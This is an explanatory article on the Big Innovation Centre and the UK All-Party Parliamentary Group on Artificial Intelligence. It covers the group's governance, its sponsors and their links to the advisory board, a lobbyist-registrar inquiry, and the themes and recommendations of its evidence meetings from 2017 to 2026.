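# The Big Innovation Centre and the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

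## What are the Big Innovation Centre and the parliamentary group on AI?

The Big Innovation Centre (the Centre) is a London think tank that works on innovation policy, intellectual property and digital technology. Since 2017 it has been the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (the AI group), an informal group of MPs and peers who meet in Parliament to hear outside speakers on AI. The Centre organises the group's programme and publishes its reports, while the parliamentarians serve as its officers and chair its meetings.

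Most of the published material on the Centre and the parliamentary group comes from the Centre itself. The main independent check is Parliament's register of all-party groups, which lists each group's officers, secretariat and declared outside benefits.

### All-party parliamentary groups

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) brings together MPs and peers of different parties who share an interest in a subject or country. These groups have "no official status within Parliament", according to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. Registered groups can call their activities "parliamentary", use a version of the portcullis badge and book rooms on the parliamentary estate. The oldest dates from 1939, and by July 2023 there were more than 800, according to two MPs in the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023).

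A select committee, by contrast, is an official committee of one of the Houses. It can call for witnesses and papers, whereas an APPG can only invite people to contribute. Governments normally reply to a select committee's reports. In *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), the House of Commons Committee on Standards gave its own powers as an example, saying it can order any MP to attend and require documents in an MP's possession that relate to its inquiries.

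In practice the difference is less clear, because many APPGs also take evidence and issue reports. When the Conservative MP Tim Loughton told the Commons that some of them act as "quasi-Select Committees", Sir Chris Bryant, the Labour MP who chaired the Committee on Standards, objected that they lack the authority of the whole House. For that reason, an APPG report should carry a notice on its front cover that it is not an official publication and that neither House has approved it. According to a summary of the rules by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, groups must also avoid presenting themselves in a way that invites confusion with a select committee. The AI group comes fairly close to breaking this rule by calling its sessions "evidence meetings" and the write-ups "Parliamentary Briefs". It also describes such a session as "a formal gathering", which is correct in the narrow sense that the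 rules count any APPG meeting with an outside speaker as formal.

The Commons first made rules for registering these groups in 1985 and revised them in 2014. A further tightening followed an inquiry that the Committee on Standards opened in October 2020. The committee thought the groups valuable but warned in 2022 that they could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to parliamentarians. Its final proposals, of April 2023, included these rules for every group:

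- It must have four officers and no more. At least two must be MPs, at least one must come from a governing party and at least one from the main opposition party. An MP must be chair, though a peer may be co-chair.
- It must have at least 20 members, and no MP may be an officer of more than six groups.
- It must hold at least two formal meetings a year, one of them an annual general meeting that elects the officers.

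Groups that receive outside benefits worth more than £1,500 in a calendar year face stricter rules. An MP from outside the group, nominated by the Speaker, chairs the annual meeting, and eight members must attend instead of five. The group must also publish an annual report, and its four officers are jointly liable for compliance. These rules apply to the AI group because outside organisations pay for its secretariat. The committee had also consulted on restricting outside secretariats in general. It found little support for that in either House and proposed banning only those that a foreign government provides or funds.

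The motion before the Commons on 19 July 2023 set 16 October as the starting date, and Bryant told MPs that existing groups would have until 31 March 2024 to hold a general meeting. Sir Peter Bottomley, whom the AI group listed as a vice-chair that September, suggested putting off the decision. APPGs lapse at a general election, and Loughton asked why the House did not wait for the next Parliament, when no group would exist until members formed it again. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) reported 553 groups before the 2024 election and 138 on 9 October, three months after it.

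### The Centre

The Big Innovation Centre originated with Will Hutton, the journalist and political economist, and the Work Foundation, a research body on employment. The Centre's current account of itself, *Shaping the future of innovation and technology*, mentions neither. It lists Birgitte Andersen as "Founder and CEO" and gives 2011 as the founding year, a date that rests on the Centre's own statement. Another of the Centre's pages, *Leadership and Advisors*, lists her as "CEO and Co-founder", which implies at least one other founder, but doesn't name one. The first page also calls the Centre an "independent think tank", which describes its work rather than its legal form. Neither page explains how or when the Centre separated from the Work Foundation.

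Andersen is the Centre's chief executive and a professor of the economics and management of innovation at Birkbeck, University of London. She has a doctorate in economics, and the Academy of Social Sciences elected her a fellow in 2025.

The Centre now does research, runs events, offers networking and advises organisations, and it advertises a "partners and clients portfolio" of more than 100 companies. The November 2025 edition of the AI group's brochure, APPG AI (2026), calls it "BIC London", but the June 2026 edition uses the older name again. The Centre says it is known for, among other things, "strong links to UK Parliament and government departments" and its work for the AI group.

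### How the AI group began and how it works

Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* dates the AI group's start to January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016. The Centre is the only source for the 2016 meeting, but the January date has better support. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a copy of the register entry on an independent website, lists the group's first registration as 29 March 2017 and the Centre's services as secretariat from 23 January, so the Centre was evidently at work two months before the group was registered.

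The group's first chair was Stephen Metcalfe, Conservative MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock. In *Driving Science & Technology*, a page on his website, Metcalfe explained that "we wanted more focus from Parliamentarians on the opportunities and risks of AI". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, led the group with him. The programme for 2023–24, APPG AI (2023), lists both men as chairs, but Metcalfe was the registered contact, who must be an MP and is formally responsible for keeping to the rules. The other officers in the first register entry included Conservative, Labour, Scottish National Party, Liberal Democrat and crossbench members.

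APPG AI's June 2026 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, divides what the group calls its governance into officers, parliamentary members, a secretariat and an advisory board.

The officers chair the meetings and are accountable for the group under the rules. The parliamentary members are the MPs and peers who have joined without taking office. The June 2026 brochure lists 30 MPs and 13 peers in this category, compared with 20 MPs and 15 peers in the 2024–25 edition. In September 2023 the fourth part of the scheme was a panel of "Expert Advisers". The list of parliamentary members replaced it after the Commons began to require at least 20 members.

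As secretariat, the Centre is responsible for the programme, the publications, "advocacy and outreach", and relations with partners. A normal year has six evidence meetings, four advisory board meetings and some special briefings. The advisory board, which had 20 members from companies, universities and policy bodies in June 2026, comments on the programme each quarter and helps the officers shape the group's strategy.

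The same advisory board appears to serve both the parliamentary group and the Centre, the think tank that administers the group. On its leadership page, the Centre writes that its advisory board gives "strategic direction and intellectual leadership" to its research, but the people listed under that heading are the AI group's advisory board.

### The officers from 2017 to 2026

The group took on many officers in its first years, when the rules required at least four and set no maximum. Fifteen of them, including thirteen vice-chairs, came off the register on 13 December 2023. They included the Labour MP Justin Madders, the Conservative peer Lord Willetts, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer and the Bishop of Oxford.

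The register entry gives no reason for the fifteen departures, but the new rules explain them well. The officers left between the rules' starting date of October 2023 and the deadline of March 2024, and a group with that many officers could not have complied without losing most of them. Seven of the fifteen, including Kramer and the bishop, are listed as ordinary members in the group's next brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, for 2024–25, which would be unlikely if they had left over a quarrel. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Dean Russell, a Conservative, were registered as vice-chairs on 24 January 2024. By May the group had the permitted four officers: Metcalfe, Butler, Russell and, evidently, Clement-Jones.

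That arrangement lasted until the general election of July 2024, when Metcalfe and Russell lost their seats and the group lapsed with the old Parliament. According to the register, its successor first met on 21 October 2024. The group's brochure lists an advisory board meeting and an evidence meeting on the shortage of AI talent for the same day, so the programme restarted at once under the same secretariat.

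Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, replaced Metcalfe as co-chair alongside Clement-Jones. Butler stayed as vice-chair, and the Conservative peer Lord Ranger of Northwood became the other vice-chair. These four meet the rules exactly, since two are MPs and both the governing party and the main opposition are represented. The group has also named two non-affiliated peers "honorary vice-chair", Lord Taylor of Warwick and, by June 2026, Baroness Uddin. Because all four registered places are full, these can only be courtesy titles. The June 2026 brochure still lists Gardner, Clement-Jones, Butler and Ranger in their posts.

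### The Blockchain group and the Centre's other secretariats

The Big Innovation Centre described itself in *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* as secretariat to three parliamentary groups, on AI, blockchain (the shared digital ledgers that underlie cryptocurrencies) and digital finance. Its more recent pages list only the AI group as current, and Andersen's biography describes her as leading the secretariat for AI "and formerly Blockchain".

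The Blockchain group worked much as the AI group does. The Centre published its reports, such as APPG Blockchain's *Blockchain for Government* (2022), which lists the Centre first among the group's sponsors. In May 2023, an article in *The Guardian* about one of the group's events drew the attention of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, who keeps the statutory register of lobbyists. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2023), the Registrar wrote to the Centre on 19 May to ask about its communications with ministers, sent the letter twice more, and issued a formal notice on 5 September. The Centre gave a substantive reply on 26 September. The Registrar closed the case on 23 October, finding that the Centre had not engaged in unregistered consultant lobbying.

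That finding rests on the Centre's written assurances, mainly that an APPG's parliamentary officers, and never the Centre, communicate with ministers on the APPG's behalf. It is also narrow, because the law covers only direct communication with a minister or permanent secretary for a paying client. A secretariat can therefore do the "advocacy and outreach" that the AI group assigns to the Centre without having to register.

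While the inquiry was still open, five parliamentarians held the inaugural meeting of a different group, which became the APPG for Blockchain Technologies. They met on 13 September 2023, with the Conservative MP Natalie Elphicke in the chair. The *Minutes from the Blockchain Technologies All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) Inaugural Meeting* record that they agreed to make the British Blockchain Association the secretariat. Parallel Parliament's *Blockchain Technologies APPG* dates the group's first registration to a week after the meeting, and lists the association as secretariat again from 17 March 2025, after the group re-formed following the election.

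The association had served a separate group, with its own name and founding meeting, since September 2023. It therefore did not take over the Centre's group in 2025, though the later register entry might suggest that it did. The closing date of the Centre's group is less clear. In June 2023 the Registrar wrote to its "former Vice Chair", which suggests that the group had already closed, or at least that this officer had left. Neither the Registrar nor the Centre has given a reason for the closure. The lobbying inquiry overlapped with it, but that is not evidence that one caused the other.

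### Two claims about the group's standing

Parliament registers the secretariats of APPGs but does not appoint them, so the June 2026 brochure is wrong to end with the statement that the Centre "is appointed by the UK Parliament as the Group's Secretariat". UK Parliament explains in its description of APPGs that many groups "choose to involve" outside organisations in their administration. The blockchain minutes record one group doing this, when a handful of members agreed on an association at a half-hour meeting. The older official guide to the rules, from the AI group's first years, likewise made each group's chair responsible for ensuring that any outside secretariat knew and followed the rules. The brochure's earlier wording, "appointed as the Group's Secretariat", is accurate if one understands that the group made the appointment.

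The other claim is that the AI group is "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on all AI-related matters. This claim had already appeared in the 2024–25 edition, and the Centre repeats it on its website. The group is not permanent, since it ceased to exist at the 2024 election and will do so again at the next. It also has no authority from either House, and the notice on the cover of APPG reports is there to make this clear.

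Other parliamentary bodies have also examined AI. The House of Lords appointed a select committee on artificial intelligence in 2017, chaired by Clement-Jones, and the Commons science and technology committee has held an inquiry into the governance of AI. Among the informal groups, the APPG on data analytics launched a report on ethical AI in June 2023. According to Policy Connect (2024), the group's secretariat, Clement-Jones chaired the launch, having become an officer of the group the month before. Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026) lists another technology group, which registered in April 2026 and also has Policy Connect as its secretariat. One of its officers, Lord Holmes of Richmond, was a vice-chair of the AI group until December 2023.

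A more modest version of the claim would be defensible, because the AI group has kept the same name and secretariat since 2017, through three general elections, whereas the Lords committee on AI finished its work in 2018.

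## Who pays for the group, and what do they receive?

Organisations that support the AI group pay the Centre, which runs the group's secretariat. For the year from October 2024, the register lists 19 payers and values the Centre's service at between £90,001 and £91,500. For some other years it lists no payers. The Centre describes what supporters receive, but the only price it has published is £250 a year for its standard membership.

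### How the payments work

The group declares the Centre's service as a benefit in kind, meaning a service given instead of money. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register, which runs to May 2024, lists no direct financial benefits for the AI group. Some other groups take cash, according to *APPG Register Changes* (2025), a comparison of two editions of the register by the civic-technology charity mySociety. The group on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the UK and the United States, received £25,000 from BAE Systems in June 2025.

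A group must register what it receives from an outside source once it totals more than £1,500 in a calendar year. The register records the value of benefits in kind in bands of £1,500, so the lowest band in mySociety's comparison starts at £1,501. An entry also gives the dates of the service and often the organisations that pay for it. It does not show how much each organisation paid, what the secretariat offered in return, or how the secretariat valued its own work.

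The office of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards handles the register entries, but the groups supply the information. According to Policy Connect's *APHG agm result form 2026* (2026), a copy of the official form for reporting an annual meeting, groups should not enclose minutes, membership lists or income and expenditure forms. The office then sends the group's chair, an MP, a copy of the entry that will appear, including what it will publish about the group's funding.

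### The declared payers since 2017

| Period of the entry | Organisations listed as paying the Centre |
|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017 to July 2020 (four entries) | None named |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
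| January 2021 to January 2023 (two yearly entries) | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 to January 2025 (two yearly entries) | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Law and accountancy firms: CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke. Other companies: AMI Limited, BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX. Universities: Brunel, Queen Mary. Other bodies: British Standards Institution, Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK |
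| January 2026 to October 2026 | None named |

Deloitte is on every list of names, as is the law firm CMS if one counts Olswang, which merged into it in 2017. Law and accountancy firms made up five of the seven payers in 2023. Microsoft and Oracle appear only in 2020. The 13 payers in 2020 are also named in a second entry, for occasional costs such as printing, outside venues and travel.

From late January 2018 to January 2020, the register does not list the payers' names. Three of the four entries from those two years describe the Centre's service only as "Secretariat". The other, which ran until July 2018, lists evidence gathering, research, printing, workshops and panels.

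The register and the Centre's publications have also differed on who supported the group. Big Innovation Centre's *APPG AI Programme 2023 24* (2023) lists 13 "Group supporters", while the register entry for 2023 names seven payers. Six organisations are on both lists. PwC is only in the register, and AMI Limited, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK and Rialto are only in the programme.

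Some of these seven may have joined after the January entry, or supported the group without paying for its secretariat. However, the next entry, in January 2024, had exactly the same names as the earlier one, and six of the seven were listed as payers in October 2024. The register may have lagged behind the Centre's list of sponsors, but the dates when these sponsors began paying are not public.

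### The value of the service

Dividing the 2024–25 value by the 19 payers gives an average of £4,737 to £4,816. This is not the price of sponsorship, because the register does not show that everyone paid the same, and a university may well have paid less than Deloitte. The 2024–25 value is also an estimate of what the service was worth to the group, and may differ from the Centre's income from sponsors.

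The amount is high for an APPG but not exceptional. Many groups in the same register declared a secretariat worth £1,501 to £3,000, while two groups that Policy Connect then served declared more than the AI group:

- The group on assistive and accessible technology had 24 payers and a value of £111,001 to £112,500. Its average, about £4,650, is close to the AI group's.
- The carbon monoxide group had seven payers, mostly from the gas industry, and a value of £127,501 to £129,000. That comes to about £18,300 each.

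The carbon monoxide group then changed its secretariat. According to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), the new secretariat's service was worth £49,501 to £51,000 for the year from October 2025, less than half the earlier figure. The declared value evidently depends a good deal on which organisation does the work, so it is a poor measure of how active or influential a group is.

### The gap in early 2026

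The AI group's register entry listing 19 payers ended on 20 October 2025. The register's 23 February 2026 edition no longer included that entry and showed "None" under the group's registrable benefits. The group had held its annual general meeting on 26 January.

mySociety's comparison for the 13 April edition shows a new entry, which the group registered on 30 March. It values the Centre's service from 26 January to 20 October 2026 at £49,501 to £51,000. That is equivalent to about £67,000 to £69,000 for a full year, roughly a quarter less than before. mySociety's comparisons for May and June list no further change to the group's entry, so any renewal after October would be in a later edition.

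The February gap is not evidence that the group broke the rules. The carers' group lost its expired secretariat entry in the same edition and also showed "None" after its annual meeting. The starting date of the AI group's new entry is a little unusual. Several groups, including those on animal welfare and assistive technology, dated their renewals from the day after the old entry expired. The AI group used the date of its annual meeting, which leaves about three months without an entry. The register contains no explanation, and the entry would look the same whether the service paused or the group just dated it differently.

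The new entry again describes the service only as "Secretariat", which doesn't show whether the Centre met the cost itself or had sponsors whom the entry does not name. The Data Centres group had also registered its secretariat in the same way, at £24,001 to £25,500. According to mySociety's June comparison, that group amended its entry in May 2026 to state that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying the consultancy iNHouse Communications for the work, and raised the value to £39,001 to £40,500.

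### Membership and sponsorship

The Centre sells membership of a network around the AI group. This differs from membership of the group itself, which is for MPs and peers. Big Innovation Centre's *APPG AI Membership* (2023), a two-page leaflet, sets out two levels. A free account gave access to publications, videos and online meetings. Standard membership cost £250 a year or £500 for two years, and added:

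- priority booking for meetings held in person, showcases and the annual reception
- the right to post on the members' forum and publish in its library
- a listing as an "official Member"
- permission to host fringe events, subject to "special rules".

An older leaflet, Big Innovation Centre's *2021 APPG AI Membership* (2023), offers much the same but gives no prices. A fee of £250 is far below the £1,500 threshold, so the register may omit many paying members.

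The Centre offers "Associate" status on its current page for the group. Associates receive invitations to events before the public announcement and a place in the group's directory. The page lists no price. The Centre also invites outside organisations there to become partners in receptions, which usually take place on the terrace of one of the Houses and have around 200 "high-level attendees".

Sponsors pay for a separate package, whose price the Centre gives only on request. According to the 2023–24 programme, the money goes towards research, publications, events, video recordings, finding speakers, the website and "policy impact", among other things.

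Since the reports and recordings are free to everyone, supporters mainly pay for contact with people in and around Parliament. The Centre is open about this. The 2023 leaflet promises members an "Opportunity to Impact the financial, social, political and regulatory future", and the Centre's current page tells prospective supporters they can question "key policy stakeholders" at the evidence meetings.

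### Payers and the advisory board

A seat on the advisory board gives an organisation a more direct part in the group's work than membership does. According to the 2023–24 programme, representatives of "our Partner organisations" sit on the board, and each of the 13 supporters listed had one seat. The stated purpose of the quarterly meetings is to "co-set strategy on topics" and comment on the group's output.

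In October 2025, the board members listed on the Centre's website still included 17 of the 19 payers in the register, or 18 if the "AIM Limited" on the website is a misprint for AMI Limited. The board had 24 listed members in all. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was the only payer clearly without a seat. This is good evidence that sponsorship and a seat normally go together, though the Centre has not published terms that guarantee sponsors a seat.

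By June 2026, the link between payment and board membership was weaker. Thirteen of the 20 board members listed in APPG AI's brochure came from organisations that paid in 2024–25, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy. The other seven came from Meta, the software company IFS, Wazoku, OC&C Strategy Consultants, the universities of Sheffield and Surrey, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

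A board seat alone does not prove that Meta or the Future of Life Institute paid. Either may have started paying after the group registered its list in November 2024, or the Centre may have invited them without charge to broaden the board. The 2026 entry lists no names, so it does not show whether either paid. Six payers from 2024–25 had no seat by June 2026, including EY, Osborne Clarke and Innovate UK.

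The board includes companies that sell AI, universities, a standards body and two organisations concerned with AI's risks. But consumer groups, trade unions and civil liberties organisations have no seats on it.

### The privacy meeting of 12 May 2025

Some of the organisations that pay for the secretariat also speak to MPs and peers at the evidence meetings it arranges. At the privacy meeting on 12 May 2025, three of the four listed evidence givers came from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, all of which were paying for the secretariat that year.

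This does not show that any of the three bought a place on the panel, or that their evidence was unsound. A consultancy, a law firm and a bank all deal with data protection in practice, and a secretariat will naturally invite people it already knows. All three also have a commercial interest in the rules, since the bank holds large amounts of customer data and the other two advise clients on them. One meeting is not enough to show whether payers speak more often than other organisations with similar expertise.

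### Criticism of outside funding

The usual criticism of privately funded secretariats is that companies can use them to buy access. The Committee on Standards has warned about this, and transparency campaigners share the concern. A secretariat suggests subjects, finds speakers and drafts reports, so the organisations that pay for it may influence what parliamentarians hear through their contact with it, even if nobody asks for a favour.

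Secretariats defend sponsorship in several ways. The British Blockchain Association, which runs the Blockchain Technologies group, says on its website that the group receives no taxpayer funding and so has to rely on sponsors. It also says that sponsors "have no say over the running of the group" and that a seat on its advisory board brings no special privileges. The Centre likewise wrote in the 2023–24 programme that the AI group "is not supported by the national budget, or tax payment". Its current page says it has always followed "anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines".

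The AI group has no budget from the state, but some public money has evidently gone to the Centre for its work on the group. Innovate UK, a public agency that funds business research, is on both the programme's list of supporters and the register's list of payers for 2024–25.

Disclosure is a better reply, at least for the years with named payers, because anyone can compare the 2024–25 list with the advisory board or with the speakers at a meeting. That comparison isn't possible for 2018 and 2019, or for the 2026 entry.

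The officers are free to ignore the advisory board, so one could still reply that parliamentarians are in control. But the Centre advertises the board as helping the officers to shape the group's strategy, so it could not easily claim, as the British Blockchain Association does, that sponsors have no say.

No critic appears to have named the AI group. The nearest case is the *Guardian* article of May 2023, which was about the Blockchain group. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists then held an inquiry, but it examined contact with ministers, not sponsorship.

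## What has the group heard and recommended?

The AI group has held evidence meetings since March 2017 and publishes the speakers' statements, often with a list of recommendations. Its clearest recommendation came in December 2017, when it asked the government to appoint a Minister for AI. Most of the later lists summarise what speakers proposed, and it is often unclear whether the parliamentarians agreed.

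### How an evidence meeting works

The Centre's programme gives each meeting a theme and questions, sometimes more than a year ahead. A theme may be chosen because the group has not covered it before. APPG AI gives this reason in its June 2026 brochure for a session on human autonomy in May 2027.

Speakers attend by invitation, but people can also put themselves forward. A leaflet from the first year, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), gave an email address for anyone interested in "giving evidence in Parliament".

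Each speaker makes a short statement, and parliamentarians and other guests ask questions. Sessions normally last 90 minutes and have up to six speakers. The January 2026 meeting had two hours for five speakers, but one still had to skip part of her statement to reach her recommendations in time.

A rapporteur from the Centre then writes up the meeting. Niki Iliadis, a researcher there, was rapporteur for the first report, APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017). Andersen was rapporteur for the January 2025 and January 2026 meetings. The Centre calls the briefs from those two meetings "a transcript and summary" and warns that they leave out some of the discussion. It calls the February 2024 brief a "creative transcript".

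The speakers' statements are the most reliable part of a brief, despite transcription errors such as "Beta" for Meta and "authentic AI" for agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answering questions). In the 2025 and 2026 briefs, the rapporteur's summary, a list of findings or priorities, comes before the statements. Neither brief mentions the group adopting its list, by vote or otherwise, so these lists are weaker evidence of the group's position than the 2017 report, which states what the group "recommends".

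### The 2017 findings

The group's first findings report, APPG AI (2017), made one "key recommendation", for a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. The minister would coordinate several bodies that the government was then setting up, including an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The report also made 25 "calls for action" in six policy areas:

| Policy area | Main calls for action |
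|---|---|
| Data | A National Data Charter on how organisations may use and reuse data; public-sector access to private data; a role for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in overseeing both data and AI |
| Skills | AI in the curriculum at every level of education; training for computer science teachers; data management courses for adults |
| Infrastructure | 5G and full-fibre broadband in every region, with a target date such as 2025; an updated cyber security strategy |
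| Innovation | Incentives for small companies to adopt AI; investment in fast-growing companies that own valuable intellectual property |
| Trade | A specialised body to promote AI exports; research into double taxation |
| Accountability | Responsibility of organisations for decisions their algorithms make; standard records of how systems reach decisions; independent auditing; company ethics boards |

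The accountability proposals are among the most specific, since they describe the records companies should keep and a body that could check them. The group did not estimate what any of the 25 proposals would cost, and the report does not show which evidence led to which proposal.

According to the report, 1,309 people took part in 15 events in 2017, including seven evidence meetings. The attendance figure comes from replies to invitations, so fewer people may have attended. The group kept all six policy areas for the following year's programme (APPG AI, 2018).

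### The 2022 recommendations

The group returned to recommendations in March 2022, after an online meeting on the government's National AI Strategy. Its brief, APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022), contains six "recommendations for policymakers":

- build a supply of people with AI skills, starting in primary school
- open AI careers to people of all backgrounds and disciplines
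- coordinate AI policy across government departments
- consult widely on standards and use them to support regulation
- invest more in research and development
- treat data as a national asset and improve its quality.

Several of these recommendations closely follow what individual speakers said. Sara El-Hanfy of Innovate UK, for example, told the meeting that the country needed to "double down" on investment, and the same phrase appears in the recommendation on research. The point about skills had broader support. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, said university lecturers could earn ten times their salary working on AI in industry. He also thought the lack of further maths teaching in state schools kept many pupils out of courses at the leading universities.

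The group went further on regulation than at least one of its speakers. The brief states that regulation is "definitely required" because self-regulation does not work for AI. Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution, one of the group's sponsors, had asked for as little regulation as possible, aimed at preventing harm.

The group's online members, surveyed before the meeting, also favoured action on governance. Of those who replied, 53% chose "Governing AI Effectively" as the most important of the strategy's three parts, while 11% chose long-term investment and 4% chose spreading the benefits across sectors and regions. The brief does not give the number of replies, so the percentages may represent only a few people.

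### How the themes changed

The 2017 meetings covered general subjects: what AI is, ethics and law, business models, governance, jobs and education, and the approaches of other countries. By 2021 the group was also examining particular government policies. That April it asked whether the National Data Strategy was ambitious enough, which is the subject of *Data Governance in the Post-Brexit Era* (APPG AI, 2021). Between June and September it held three meetings on what the National AI Strategy should contain.

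OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The group met in July 2023 to discuss an industrial strategy for AI and wrote up the discussion in *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (APPG AI, 2023). In February 2024 it met to discuss the government's plans for AI regulation.

The group's 2024–25 brochure (APPG AI, 2024) lists generative AI, misinformation and deepfakes among its themes. "AI Safety and Ethical AI" is a single entry in a long list that also includes finance, the skills gap and smart cities. The following year's brochure (APPG AI, 2025) repeats much of that list and includes health care and education. In 2025 the group held meetings on AI in government, digital governance (APPG AI, *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility*, 2025) and privacy. The Information Commissioner,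 John Edwards, spoke at the privacy meeting (APPG AI, *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?*, 2025).

The 2026–27 programme has 14 regular evidence meetings over two years. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **Industry and national capability (four meetings):** AI growth zones, which are areas for new computing infrastructure; dependence on foreign technology; robotics; and AI hardware.
- **Public services and society (five):** welfare, education, young people's views, economic inequality and human autonomy.
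- **International affairs and defence (two):** the UK's position amid geopolitical tension, and national security.
- **Other subjects (three):** autonomous vehicles, the environment and future AI technologies.

None of the 14 is mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The subject comes up most directly in the January 2026 session on future technologies, where one of six topics was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. The questions for that topic included how to align such systems with human aims and how countries could jointly oversee them. Other kinds of safety come up more often, for example in the sessions on vehicles, welfare decisions and autonomous weapons.

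ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit changed the group's vocabulary more than its priorities. AI adoption, skills and public services were prominent in 2017 and still make up much of its programme.

The January 2026 meeting has a published brief, with photographs of those present. The brochure describes the later sessions in the future tense, so it shows only that they were planned. It lists growth zones for 9 March, technology sovereignty for 18 May, young people's views for 15 June, geopolitics for 7 September, autonomous vehicles for 19 October and welfare for 16 November. It also lists two joint events, one with the parliamentary group on fusion energy and the other with a forum of four digital regulators. The spring meetings probably went ahead, since the group still listed them in June.

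### February 2024: voluntary or binding rules

On 26 February 2024 the group questioned Saqib Bhatti, the minister for technology and the digital economy, about the government's response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. The government, which had published the response on 6 February, wanted existing regulators to apply a common set of principles in their own sectors, without a general AI law like the European Union's.

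According to APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), Bhatti said the most capable AI systems would eventually need binding rules. For now, the government would rely on voluntary cooperation, with the AI Safety Institute testing companies' models. He feared that legislating too early would put innovation at risk. Regulators had until the end of April to publish their plans and would share £10 million to improve their expertise.

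Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, welcomed the general approach but called for mandatory reporting by developers and for the commitments made at Bletchley to become binding "sooner rather than later". One reason was that suppliers trying to sell AI to BT often could not answer basic questions about their own systems, and she thought smaller customers would find it even harder to get answers. Another was that companies were limiting AI to internal uses because they worried about harm to customers. She thought better information about risks would encourage adoption.

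Yatin Mahandru, of the technology company Cognizant, doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with private companies. He suggested that government departments work with business to lead the way in using AI.

Clement-Jones pressed the minister on how a voluntary system could work if regulators only set out their intentions and had no power to make companies comply. Bhatti replied that the time for binding measures was "not now" and that a European Parliament negotiator had praised the UK's approach, but he did not explain how the voluntary system would be enforced.

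Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked the most direct question about advanced AI. He wanted to know what rules for highly capable systems would look like once the government introduced them. Bhatti referred him to the white paper response and acknowledged that it did not cover everything. He added that the government would not "stand idly by" if developers left the voluntary process.

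David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London, thought safety was already getting too much attention. He said the debate had narrowed over the previous six months and that the UK risked losing its lead in the wider field of responsible AI. He proposed strict transparency and accountability requirements for organisations, which he thought would not restrict technical innovation. Bhatti refused to put some principles ahead of others.

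Parliamentarians also raised copyright, bias, election misinformation and liability for crimes committed with AI. Bhatti confirmed that a government working group had failed to agree on a voluntary code on copyright. The brief records no joint conclusion or recommendation, but it names the questioners and prints their exchanges with the minister, so it shows disagreement more clearly than the group's later briefs.

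### January 2025: AI in government

The group met on 20 January 2025, shortly after the government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. More than 70 people attended. Three of the six speakers came from companies that were paying for the secretariat that year.

The most optimistic figures came from Rachel Astall of Beam, a social enterprise that sells Magic Notes. This AI tool records social workers' conversations and drafts their reports, which the workers then check. In APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), Astall cited evaluations by councils and a University of Warwick team in which the tool saved each worker more than eight hours a week. She calculated that 100,000 users would save over 7,500 years of time annually, worth more than £40 million a week.

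The evaluations are useful evidence, but the national estimate is less convincing. Eight hours a week for 100,000 people is about 42 million hours a year, or roughly 4,700 calendar years or more than 20,000 working years. Neither matches Astall's figure. The money estimate also depends on valuing each hour at about £50 and on savings in the councils studied carrying over to the whole country.

Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute recommended a more gradual approach, in which departments would divide a process such as a passport application into small steps, like checking a photograph, and automate the suitable ones. Her team estimated that central government completes about a billion of these steps a year, of which 120 million are highly suitable for AI. She warned that attempts to automate whole processes often suffered from poor design and public opposition.

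Morgan Rees of the consultancy Capgemini described a more ambitious use. One foreign government had used AI on aerial images to find over 20,000 undeclared swimming pools and almost €100 million in recoverable tax. Rees expected that a future system could also start legal proceedings automatically. Dorobantu had warned about this kind of complete automation, but the brief records no debate between them.

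Jon Atkin, of the software company Favom, said public bodies bought from familiar brands and shut out smaller suppliers. He had a commercial interest, since a sister company of Favom runs a purchasing scheme for small technology firms. David Fearne of Cognizant wanted higher standards for explaining AI decisions and described a pension provider that had cut an audit of customer documents from several weeks to three minutes.

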